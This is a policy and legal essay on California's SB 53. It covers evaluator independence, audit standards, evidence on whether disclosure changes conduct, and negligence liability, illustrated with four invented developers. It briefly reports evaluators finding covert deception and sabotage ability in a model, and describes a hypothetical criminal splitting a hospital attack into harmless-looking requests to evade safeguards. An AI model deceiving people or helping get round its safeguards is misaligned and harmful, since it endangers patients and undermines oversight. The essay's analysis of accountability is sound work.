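Only a contract or a law can guarantee access, funding and the right to publish for an outside evaluator working inside a company, because the company controls the building, the computer accounts and probably the money. An evaluator who can't publish without permission may be able to persuade managers privately, but she can't warn anyone else. After a year of working closely with the same engineers, she may also start to see things their way. Bank regulators, who station examiners inside large banks, have long worried about this.

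Another gap is that an evaluator employed by another organisation would probably not be a "covered employee" under SB 53's whistleblower rules, even if she knew as much as the staff who are. The proposed extension to contractors might protect her, depending on its wording.

The pledges are also voluntary. A company that withdrew one wouldn't violate SB 53 unless it had written the pledge into its framework. But it could break the rule on misleading statements if it told the public that evaluators had full access while withholding important systems from them. A company that means to keep its pledge could make it enforceable by adding it to the framework.

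### Are there enough auditors and standards?

The evaluation ecosystem that Ziosi and her colleagues want California to strengthen already includes some capable testers, and the GPT-5.3-Codex card describes the work of two evaluation companies. Irregular tested the model's hacking skills, and Apollo Research tested whether it would deceive people or sabotage AI research. Apollo found low but not zero rates of covert deception. When Apollo told the model to try sabotage, it was better at it than any model the company had tested before. These findings are useful, but neither company was checking whether OpenAI had complied with SB 53.

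A compliance auditor needs to understand such tests and trace decisions through emails, meeting notes and computer logs. Teams could combine accounting firms' experience with records and AI evaluators' knowledge of the models, but they would have to compete for staff with developers that pay very well. If a dozen large companies needed auditors in the same year, the same few specialists might work for most of them. A firm that earned much of its income from two or three developers would find it hard to publish anything that could make one of them leave.

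AI auditors also have few standards to apply. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed outside rules, but an AI auditor often has only the company's own framework. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether a safeguard is "appropriate". STREAM would help only with reporting chemical and biological tests.

Mowshowitz writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could publish rules before the first Illinois audits. SB 53 already requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The companies have the technical knowledge to write good rules, but they have an obvious interest in rules they already meet. Publishing drafts for criticism and giving outside experts real votes would make the rules more credible.

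Auditors can do much compliance work without a complete set of standards, so waiting for one would be a mistake. They can already check whether a promised test took place, whether the right person approved a release and whether a public summary matches the internal result. Until they can also judge whether a model is safe enough, which will take longer, their reports should state plainly that they examined only whether the company kept its own rules.

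## Does compulsory disclosure make companies more careful?

As of early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, nobody has shown that it has made an AI company safer. The best before-and-after evidence is about what companies write rather than what they do. Disclosure laws in other industries have sometimes changed conduct, but several of the best-known successes look weaker on closer study.

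### Who has to read the documents?

Publishing a document does not by itself make a company more careful. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes a demanding "action cycle" in which readers must see, understand and act on the information, and the company must then notice their response and change its behaviour. Disclosure could make AI companies more careful in at least six ways, each involving different readers.

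| Source of pressure | Who must read | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Businesses and people choosing a model | Tell which model is safer, and switch to it |
| Investors | Shareholders and lenders | Estimate what a failure would cost, then sell or demand changes |
| Insurers | Underwriters | Price the risk, or refuse to cover it |
| Comparison among developers | Researchers, journalists, rivals | Score companies on one scale and embarrass the worst |
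| Internal discipline | The company's own managers | Notice a problem while writing it down, and fix it |
| Later regulation | Legislators and officials | See what is going wrong across companies, and change the law |

Of these, customers probably put the least pressure on frontier AI developers to be careful. A bank that buys a coding model gains little from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon, so it has little reason to pay more for them.

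Investors have more at stake, but much of the harm would fall on other people, and the information investors get is patchy. Federal securities rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. A privately held developer has no such duty, and a model's alarming behaviour in a test may not count as material anyway. Insurers have good reason to read disclosures closely because they would have to pay for some of the damage. But they usually set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from.

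Compulsory disclosure can make a company more careful even if no outsider reads the report. Suppose a manager has to sign a report stating that the company tested the final version of its model. She asks the engineers, learns that they tested an earlier one, and orders another test. Weil and colleagues cite research on chemical companies that cut toxic pollution before the press or public reacted to the figures, and on water agencies that also acted early.

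### Did the Toxics Release Inventory cut pollution?

The US Toxics Release Inventory is the usual example of disclosure that works. Since 1987, industrial plants have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by 46% from 1988 to 1995. The reporting law set no limit on releases, so publicity appeared to have caused the drop.

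However, the plants supply the numbers themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions plants reported with the concentrations EPA monitors measured. When reported emissions fell, measured concentrations did not always fall similarly. That doesn't prove the plants cheated, since a monitor can also pick up pollution from other sources.

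Marchi and Hamilton also used Benford's law, which describes a pattern in many large sets of measurements: about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Figures that depart from this pattern may be unreliable. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues built on this method in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), using a change in regulation as a natural experiment. They found that reporting on lead had become more accurate, so a flawed disclosure system can get better.

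Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. A ProPublica journalist investigated public data on the EPA's website that appeared to show dangerous emissions in Portland, and found that the data was wrong. Nobody had protested about the data before then, which suggests that few people were reading it.

Even where pollution really fell, disclosure may explain only part of the drop. The economist Linda Bui linked petroleum refineries' reports to census data on each plant and used differences between states' toxics rules. She concluded that public disclosure may have contributed to the reported cuts but was not their only cause. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior* explains that the effects of disclosure are hard to separate from those of regulation because a rule on one pollutant can lead a refinery to change its whole process, which also changes its releases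 of chemicals the rule doesn't cover.

AI developers' test results have the same weakness as the plants' figures, and SB 53 provides no counterpart to the EPA's monitors.

### Restaurants, annual reports and heart surgery

*What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) opens with the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post in 1998. Diners can understand a letter in the window and eat elsewhere if the grade is poor. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and estimated that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Weil and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie's study as evidence that some ratings are "highly effective".

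But in 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with better data, and the effect did not hold up. A salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades arrived, so illness there would probably have fallen anyway. Researchers can misread the effect of even a simple grade on a common illness, so it will be much harder to measure how a 200-page report affects the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

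Company annual reports are a closer match for AI safety documents because they too are long, technical and written with help from lawyers. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that US public companies' annual reports became longer and more repetitive between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate (standard wording that could fit almost any company) and less specific information. Three of the 150 topics they tracked accounted for nearly all the extra length, and one of these was the description of risks.

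Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients there with those in other states and found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients and that results had worsened for sicker ones. An AI developer could respond similarly by promising fewer hard tests in its framework, which would leave it with fewer bad results to publish.

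### The case against mandated disclosure

Legislators like disclosure laws. Fung, Graham and Weil counted 133 federal policies of this kind between 1996 and 2005, according to *Sunlight Solution*, the American Prospect's review of their book. In the book, *Full Disclosure* (2007), they examined eighteen policies and judged that such laws are often ineffective or counterproductive. The successful ones, they argue, are accurate, keep ahead of companies looking for loopholes, and above all meet the needs of ordinary citizens.

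The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) go much further in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argue that failure is inherent in the technique because lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to collect and explain it honestly, and readers have to find, understand and use it. They think that this rarely happens, and that the costs usually exceed the benefits even when it does. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that they overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

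Their argument is about standard information meant to help someone make a choice, such as a borrower comparing loans or a patient considering surgery. SB 53 can work without that kind of reader if a few specialists read a framework and tell everyone else what it says. *Targeting Transparency* also gives third parties an important role in translating complex information.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's more directly applicable objection is that disclosure can drive out better regulation, because a legislature that has passed a disclosure law can claim to have dealt with the problem. California enacted SB 53 after Newsom vetoed a bill with real safety requirements, and New York removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases before the ban took effect. But disclosure may not have displaced anything in California, since the stronger bill had already failed. What California learns from the SB 53 filings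 could instead lead it to adopt stricter rules.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

The small number of companies makes their disclosures easier to scrutinize. One researcher can read every framework, which nobody could do for every restaurant menu or mortgage contract. Expert readers such as SaferAI and the Midas Project have found problems that ordinary customers would have missed. But these readers have little power over a company unless a journalist, a large customer or the Attorney General listens to them.

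The rarity of the harm is a serious obstacle to making AI developers more careful through disclosure. A dirty restaurant kitchen makes people ill often enough for someone to notice, whereas a developer could rate a dangerous model as low risk for years before anything went wrong. Near misses would give earlier feedback, but SB 53 lets companies leave many of them unreported.

Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for alternatives to disclosure when there are no agreed measurements, when a risk can't be communicated clearly, or when the agency lacks the capacity to oversee the disclosure system. All three problems arise with frontier AI. Developers disagree about thresholds, a rating of "low" means little to an outsider, and the governor's budget gave Cal OES two positions for the work.

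Anthropic's inconclusive biological tests suggest that standards written into law would have the same measurement problem. Disclosure at least lets scientists compare methods and argue about them, which is a decent reason to start with it but doesn't justify requiring nothing more.

### What has changed in companies' frameworks?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers the only known before-and-after comparison. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published its own account of the changes, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn what had changed.

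Developers' accounts of the eight revisions properly identified only 36% of the 392 material changes. They named only the commitment or its general subject for another 34%, and gave no hint of the remaining 30%. Developers failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that they were hiding anything, since the people who write a changelog may be keener to describe what they have added.

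The table divides the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The figures for new commitments are calculated from Zhu's counts.

| | Before 2026 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with an account | 3 | 5 |
| Changes not properly identified | 60% (92 of 153) | 67% (160 of 239) |
| New commitments, as a share of all changes | 26% (40 of 153) | 46% (111 of 239) |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them (all twelve revisions) | 78% | 72% |

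SB 53 did not coincide with clearer accounts, but eight revisions are too few to show whether it had any effect. The companies in the two columns also differ, and Meta alone supplied 57 of the 111 new commitments. Some of the documents are voluntary policies, and the Act's duty to justify changes may not apply to them.

The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would also work. In one Anthropic revision he traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's prose accounts left two of them unclear.

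The main limitation of Zhu's work is that he coded the changes with help from AI models, and only AI models checked the coding independently. Their coding matched his fairly well on which changes were material, but much less on whether an explanation was full or partial. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that the accounts leave a lot out.

### Are companies writing more guardedly?

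There is little sign that legal exposure has made the documents shorter. Framework revisions since January have added many commitments, and Anthropic's system cards are still hundreds of pages long. Vague wording is the more likely problem, as it was with annual reports.

The best evidence that compulsory disclosure leads companies to promise less is that OpenAI's compliance framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards where its voluntary policy has specific ones. This is what we would expect if lawyers had removed the promises that were easiest to enforce. But the compliance framework also serves as a summary for the EU, which could explain some of the lost detail. Anthropic's compliance framework, by contrast, promises a changelog that California doesn't require.

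Some of the vagueness predates the Act. When Google DeepMind removed the number from its AI research threshold in 2025, it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, according to Zhu. Lawyers' worries about liability are therefore only one possible cause. Developers may also have lost confidence in their tests or wanted more freedom to compete.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because regulators could later use the written record against them. It concedes that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. The argument is reasonable for false statements but weaker for vague ones, which give a later investigator little to disprove.

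A fair test would compare successive reports from the same company and count how many results came with figures, methods and limits. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) provides a rough baseline from just before the Act took effect. Of the 100 model cards (short documents describing a model) it covered, more than 90% included the technical categories, but often fewer than half included the safety-critical ones. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index also predates the Act, and neither study had a known follow-up by early December 2026.

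### Has disclosure made the models safer?

Comparing developers has produced plenty of criticism but less visible improvement. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's expert panel graded nine companies on safety, and Anthropic came first with a C+. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek had not answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, said the index did not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models, and a bad grade puts little pressure on a company that rejects the grading.

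Comparison can also lower standards, because a company that sees how little its rivals promise may decide to promise less. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The Korean newspaper report *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) adds that the weakened commitments included conditions for halting development, and that the institute feared the changes would push other companies to relax their rules.

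These findings still concern commitments. To show that models had become safer, researchers would need evidence such as outside testers succeeding less often when they attack each new model with the same effort, or companies delaying releases because a safeguard had failed.

Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to SB 53. The EU's duties began five months before California's, and the models and tests keep changing. SB 53 also covers all the leading American developers, so there is no similar group of companies without a mandate to compare them with.

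Ziosi and her co-authors hope that California's experience will provide evidence for federal policy. The state's November proposals to widen incident reporting show that officials are already revising the system. The companies themselves publicly announced the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident behind the debate, so it isn't yet evidence that officials are learning what they need to know from SB 53's confidential filings.

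## How do the reports help tell negligence from unforeseeable harm?

The documents that SB 53 requires may matter most after a disaster, when injured people sue. They date from before the harm, so they can help a court work out what the developer knew and could have done. They help less in deciding how much care was enough, because that partly depends on probabilities nobody can measure well.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Each state has its own tort law, and much about how it applies to AI is unsettled. In October 2024 the American Law Institute (ALI), whose summaries of judge-made law influence US courts, approved a project to identify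 principles for harm caused by AI.

### What does an injured person have to prove?

A person who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

- Duty: the developer owed her reasonable care. Companies generally owe this to everyone whose body or property their activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used the product.
- Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken in the same circumstances.
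- Causation: the lack of care led to the harm, and the harm was a foreseeable result of it.
- Damage: she suffered an injury or lost property. Negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, who may have no negligence claim even if the developer was careless.

A harm is foreseeable if the developer could have anticipated that general kind of harm when it made its decision. A developer that releases a model with strong hacking skills can anticipate attacks on hospitals without knowing which hospital or which software flaw. But a court should not blame it for not running a test invented six months after the release.

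A developer will struggle to call the disasters covered by SB 53 unforeseeable, because companies' own frameworks discuss weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect such acknowledgements to support a finding that serious misuse was foreseeable. They also call foreseeability "nebulous and pliable", because judges sometimes describe a harm as unforeseeable when they really think liability would be unfair.

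Most disputes will probably be about breach instead, meaning whether the developer took reasonable care. The developer could anticipate a cyberattack, but reasonable testing might not have revealed the weakness that made this one possible. People may then call the harm unforeseeable, but the developer's real defence is that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies said they had taken reasonable precautions. A California law, AB 316, also bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

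### How much care is enough?

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and he expressed the reasoning as a formula. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

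B < P × L

Suppose a developer could delay a release by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks. The delay would cost $60 million, and the disaster the developer fears would cause $20 billion in harm. Some risk would remain after the delay, so P is the amount by which the delay reduces the chance of disaster. The delay breaks even when P is $60 million divided by $20 billion, or 0.3 percentage points.

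| Reduction in the chance of disaster | Expected harm avoided | Does the formula require the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | Yes |
| 0.3% | $60 million | Break-even |
| 0.1% | $20 million | No |
| 0.01% | $2 million | No |

Competent experts could disagree about which row is right, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and a test of a model's capabilities doesn't show how many criminals will try to use them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute this definition of negligence. It also warns against accepting developers' common practice of confidently predicting benefits and then claiming that harms were impossible to predict.

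If the same model would help hospitals find and fix flaws in their software, a six-week delay would delay those fixes too, and that loss belongs on the B side. Ramakrishnan considers counting such losses a major advantage of negligence over stricter rules, which can push a developer to withhold a useful model because the developer pays for the harms but doesn't collect all the benefits.

The formula's result is much clearer for cheap precautions. A $100,000 test would be worth running if it reduced the chance of the $20 billion disaster by 1 in 200,000. Acting on a bad result would cost more, but the developer could then repeat the calculation with better information.

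Jurors don't normally do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. But figures in a company's files can still guide them. If the company's staff estimated before the release that a delay would reduce the risk by 1%, its lawyers will have trouble persuading a jury that 0.01% was the only reasonable estimate.

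### What can the documents prove?

The documents are most directly useful for proving notice, meaning that the developer knew or should have known about a risk. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), it is well established in product cases that a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove knowledge or foreseeability. Other companies' reports can also help prove notice. If three rivals have published results on a dangerous ability, a developer should have known that its own model might have it, even if it never looked.

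Reports can also show that a precaution was available. A system card that describes a working filter is evidence that such a filter was technically possible when the card was published, though a smaller company might still argue that it couldn't afford one.

When several companies report taking the same precaution, their reports are evidence of industry custom. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat failure to follow safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following such customs is a weaker defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost two barges. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. AI companies could be in the same position, since Stelling and her colleagues gave twelve safety frameworks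 a median score of only 18%.

Before the mandates, outsiders often couldn't tell which safety practices were customary. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, complained that opaque safety practices made it hard to verify companies' claims or establish liability after a harm. Published frameworks and reports should make it easier to compare a company's practices with the custom, at least where companies give details.

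A company's breach of its own rules is also useful evidence of negligence. Courts usually let jurors hear about it but do not treat it as conclusive, because a company may set itself a higher standard than reasonable care. If every broken internal rule counted as negligence, careful companies would have a reason to write fewer rules. Under SB 53, however, a large developer that breaks its official framework violates the Act. Breaking a voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is still ordinary evidence.

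Finally, a developer can use its records to show diligence. A plaintiff can normally use a company's own statements against it, but a company that offers its own report to prove that a test took place may face a hearsay objection. It will usually need the underlying business records or a witness to the test. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep their test logs, but keeping them would be wise.

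### The same harm from four developers

Suppose a criminal tells an AI model to attack hospitals' computers and leaves it running unattended. Over a weekend it disables systems at dozens of hospitals, and 120 patients die. The criminal got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into many requests that looked harmless on their own. Here are four invented developers that might have made the model:

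| Developer | Before the release |
|---|---|
| Birch | Found that the trick worked in 30% of attempts, delayed the release and reduced the figure to 0.5% |
| Cedar | Found the same 30%, released the model on schedule and planned to fix the problem later |
| Elm | Never tested for the trick, although researchers had published a test and two rivals were using it |
| Fir | Hired skilled outsiders, whose 2,000 attempts with every published version of the trick all failed; the criminal used a new version |

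Birch's records prove that it knew about the danger, so it cannot call the attack unforeseeable. But they also give it a good defence on breach, because they show that it accepted a delay and measured the improvement. The families' lawyers would focus on the 0.5% of attempts that still succeed. If attempts are independent, a criminal who makes 200 of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200). The lawyers could also ask why Birch didn't suspend accounts after repeated failures, which would have taken little effort.

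Cedar has the worst record, because its files show that it knew about the risk, had a precaution in mind and put the schedule first. Jurors might conclude that it consciously disregarded the danger and add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish. Cedar would have to show that the fix was unreasonably expensive, or that the criminal would have succeeded anyway.

Elm has no document showing that it knew about the weakness, but that isn't a defence if a reasonable developer would have looked for it. The rivals' reports show that companies were using a test for it. If Elm promised the test in its framework, it also violated SB 53. If it didn't, the families would depend more on expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan expects independent experts to be hard to find, because many evaluators used to work for the leading developers, and their organisations rely on those developers for access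 to models.

The record strongly favours Fir. All 2,000 of its testers' attempts failed, so the true success rate for the techniques they tried was probably below 0.15%. This limit doesn't apply to techniques they never tried, but reasonable care doesn't require a company to imagine every possible attack. A court would still want to know whether the outsiders tested the final version and whether Fir ignored any warnings after the release, since a model that passed its tests in May could need new safeguards by August.

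Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves in a way that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, the jury should be allowed to infer a breach from that behaviour alone. The families could then get their case to a jury without finding an incriminating document. Fir would rely on its testing records to rebut the inference, while Elm would have little evidence to offer.

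### Would more care have prevented the attack?

Even a clear breach doesn't prove causation. The families suing Elm must show that the missing test would probably have revealed the weakness, that Elm would have acted on the result, and that its action would have stopped the attack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor (not the Weil who co-wrote *Targeting Transparency*), has argued that the opacity of AI models will make causation hard to prove.

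Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proving causation when proof is difficult and the breach is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. A strong record of breach can therefore help fill a gap in the proof of causation. This would help the families most against Cedar, whose files identify the weakness the criminal used.

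Another difficulty is that the criminal is also responsible for the harm. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to treat a third party's misuse as an "intervening cause" that protects the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Some courts may be more protective. They have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought liability would be socially undesirable or too hard to administer.

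*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer should be able to blame a jailbreak only if it was sophisticated, because otherwise a company with weak safeguards could escape liability by blaming the person who got past them. Under that approach, Fir could cite the criminal's ingenuity in its defense, but Cedar could not, because its own staff had already found the trick.

Several parties may also share the blame. The hospitals might have failed to fix known software flaws, and another company might have built the tool that connected the model to the internet. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care but doesn't settle how to divide fault among the parties. It proposes using the log of interactions between people and the AI system as the main evidence. But a developer that lets users download the model and run it on their own machines may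 never have that log.

### What does the wording of SB 53 add?

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk. A developer that publishes its assessment of a risk under the Act therefore leaves evidence that it considered that risk. It can still argue that it assessed the risk carefully and found it too small to be material. After any disaster, a court would still have to decide whether a reasonable developer could have anticipated it.

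The California Legislature also found that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". This resembles Hand's reasoning, since a larger potential loss calls for more care. But the Act contains no enforceable duty of due care. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have gone further by requiring developers to adopt protocols embodying a "duty to take reasonable care", as quoted by the legal publication Lawfare.

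Injured people can't sue for a breach of SB 53's disclosure duties, but the Act preserves their existing rights and remedies. The families can sue for negligence under ordinary law and present a violation of the Act as evidence.

They might also invoke negligence per se, a doctrine that treats violating a safety statute as negligence in itself. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence if it caused the injury, the injury came from the kind of event the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

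Suppose Elm promised the missing test in its framework. The families have a reasonable argument, because skipping the test violated a statute meant to protect the public from disasters like this one. They would still have to prove that the violation caused the deaths. If Elm had instead published its transparency report two days late, that violation would have been unrelated to the deaths. The argument would also be weaker if the attack had killed only 20 people, since the Act is aimed at larger disasters.

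Elm's best answer is that the Legislature never set a standard of care for testing, because each company writes its own framework. If Elm promised the test and a rival didn't, skipping it would be presumptively negligent for Elm but not for the rival. A judge might well find that odd and treat the broken promise as strong evidence of negligence without applying the presumption.

Complying with SB 53 doesn't prove that a developer was careful, because a developer can fully follow a weak framework and still be negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature provides otherwise.

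### Can a court judge the decision fairly afterwards?

If Birch tightens its filter a week after the attack, the families generally can't use the change to prove that Birch was negligent in using the old one. Federal and California courts both exclude evidence of later repairs for that purpose, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The families could still use the new filter to rebut Birch if it claims that a better one was impossible.

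SB 53 could test the limits of this rule, because it requires a large developer to publicly justify any material change to its framework. Courts often exclude evidence of the repair but admit the investigation that led to it. If Birch wrote that its investigation had found the old limit "too permissive", a court might let jurors read that sentence, so Birch's lawyers will probably suggest blander wording.

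Hindsight bias is harder to exclude. People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A juror who has heard about 120 deaths may struggle to believe that anyone ever thought the risk was small. Dated reports help by showing how the risk looked before the attack.

But the reports can also make the bias worse. A developer that describes 200 possible dangers will probably have mentioned the one that later occurred, and a lawyer can show that paragraph on its own. A fair court would ask how serious that warning looked beside the other 199, and what the company did about risks that seemed equally serious at the time.

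### Do candid companies make things worse for themselves?

A company that looks for dangers creates evidence that it knew about them. Ramakrishnan argues that liability therefore gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, even though society relies on them to discover those risks. Cedar and Elm released models with the same weakness, but Cedar is more exposed to punitive damages because it ran the test. A lawyer who cared only about liability might therefore advise other companies not to run such tests.

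A riskier choice about release can also make causation harder to prove. If a developer offers a model through its own servers, its logs may later prove that a criminal used it. If the developer publishes the weights instead, victims may never be able to identify the model, even though a jury could find the decision to publish negligent.

SB 53 only partly solves this problem. Its penalties for false statements discourage a company from lying about its results, but not from avoiding a test it never promised to run. The law exempts confidential filings from public-records requests, but it doesn't expressly protect the same information in a lawsuit, and the company will have its own copies of what it filed.

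The strongest reply is that not testing is also risky. Elm can still lose because a reasonable developer would have run the test. Birch's candid record is its best defence. Ramakrishnan points out that under a negligence rule, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from a ruinous judgment. The dilemma is therefore worst for a company that expects to find problems it doesn't want to fix. But even Birch has admitted in writing that one attack in 200 would succeed.

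Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make ignorance more expensive. A developer that negligently caused harm would pay extra damages if it had failed to investigate and disclose that harm, or if it had employed no independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, the officers and directors of a developer without such evaluators might be personally liable. He doubts these changes would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent bodies the power to check.

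### Should good reports protect a company from lawsuits?

Another response is to reward disclosure with a safe harbour. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this the "carrot" and ordinary liability the "stick". The "net" is a no-fault scheme that would compensate victims quickly.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from tort claims over users' misuse. The developers would still be liable for harm from their own use of their models and for breaches of statutes. In a milder version of the proposal, courts would presume that a developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Full protection could end a claim by Cedar's victims at once, but under the milder version they could use Cedar's own files to rebut the presumption.

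Illinois considered a broad safe harbour in 2026. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February under the title Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, which is easily confused with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act that the state later enacted. The text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not have been liable for such a harm if it:

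- had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- had published a transparency report at the time of release.

This would have removed liability for ordinary negligence in the worst disasters, in exchange for documents that developers largely write themselves. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of tests, thresholds and safeguards. Birch and Fir would probably have qualified. So would Elm, unless its protocol had promised the missing test, even though any reasonable developer would have run that test. Cedar would have lost the protection only if it had been reckless or had broken its protocol.

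Other provisions made the protection even easier to get. A developer didn't have to meet the publishing requirements if it saw no reason to expect the new model to differ materially, in its abilities or risks, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework, so its California documents might have protected it in Illinois.

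OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no vote on the bill, which the Senate sent back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, still lists it as in committee. OpenAI has also endorsed the approach of SB 315 and its California and New York counterparts as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

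A presumption of reasonable care would be easier to defend than SB 3444, particularly if a company could earn it only through competent outside testing. Companies would have a reason to look for problems, and victims could still recover damages from a company that found a serious problem and did nothing.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which the law already treats as abnormally dangerous. If courts extended that rule to this attack, all four developers, including Fir, could be liable. But courts are generally reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. They could also apply product liability, parts of which are strict, but whether software counts as a product is unsettled.

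Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability is easier to apply because judges and jurors don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to invent safeguards that no standard yet requires. In a 2026 paper, he adds that negligence can't deal with dangerous behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken.

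Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing the model at all can be careless. A Pennsylvania court took that view of medicines in 2014, holding that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

His main objection to strict liability concerns bankruptcy. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible disaster costing $200 billion, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show its expected cost, including safety spending, if it can never lose more than its assets.

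| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if jurors accept the advanced programme as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

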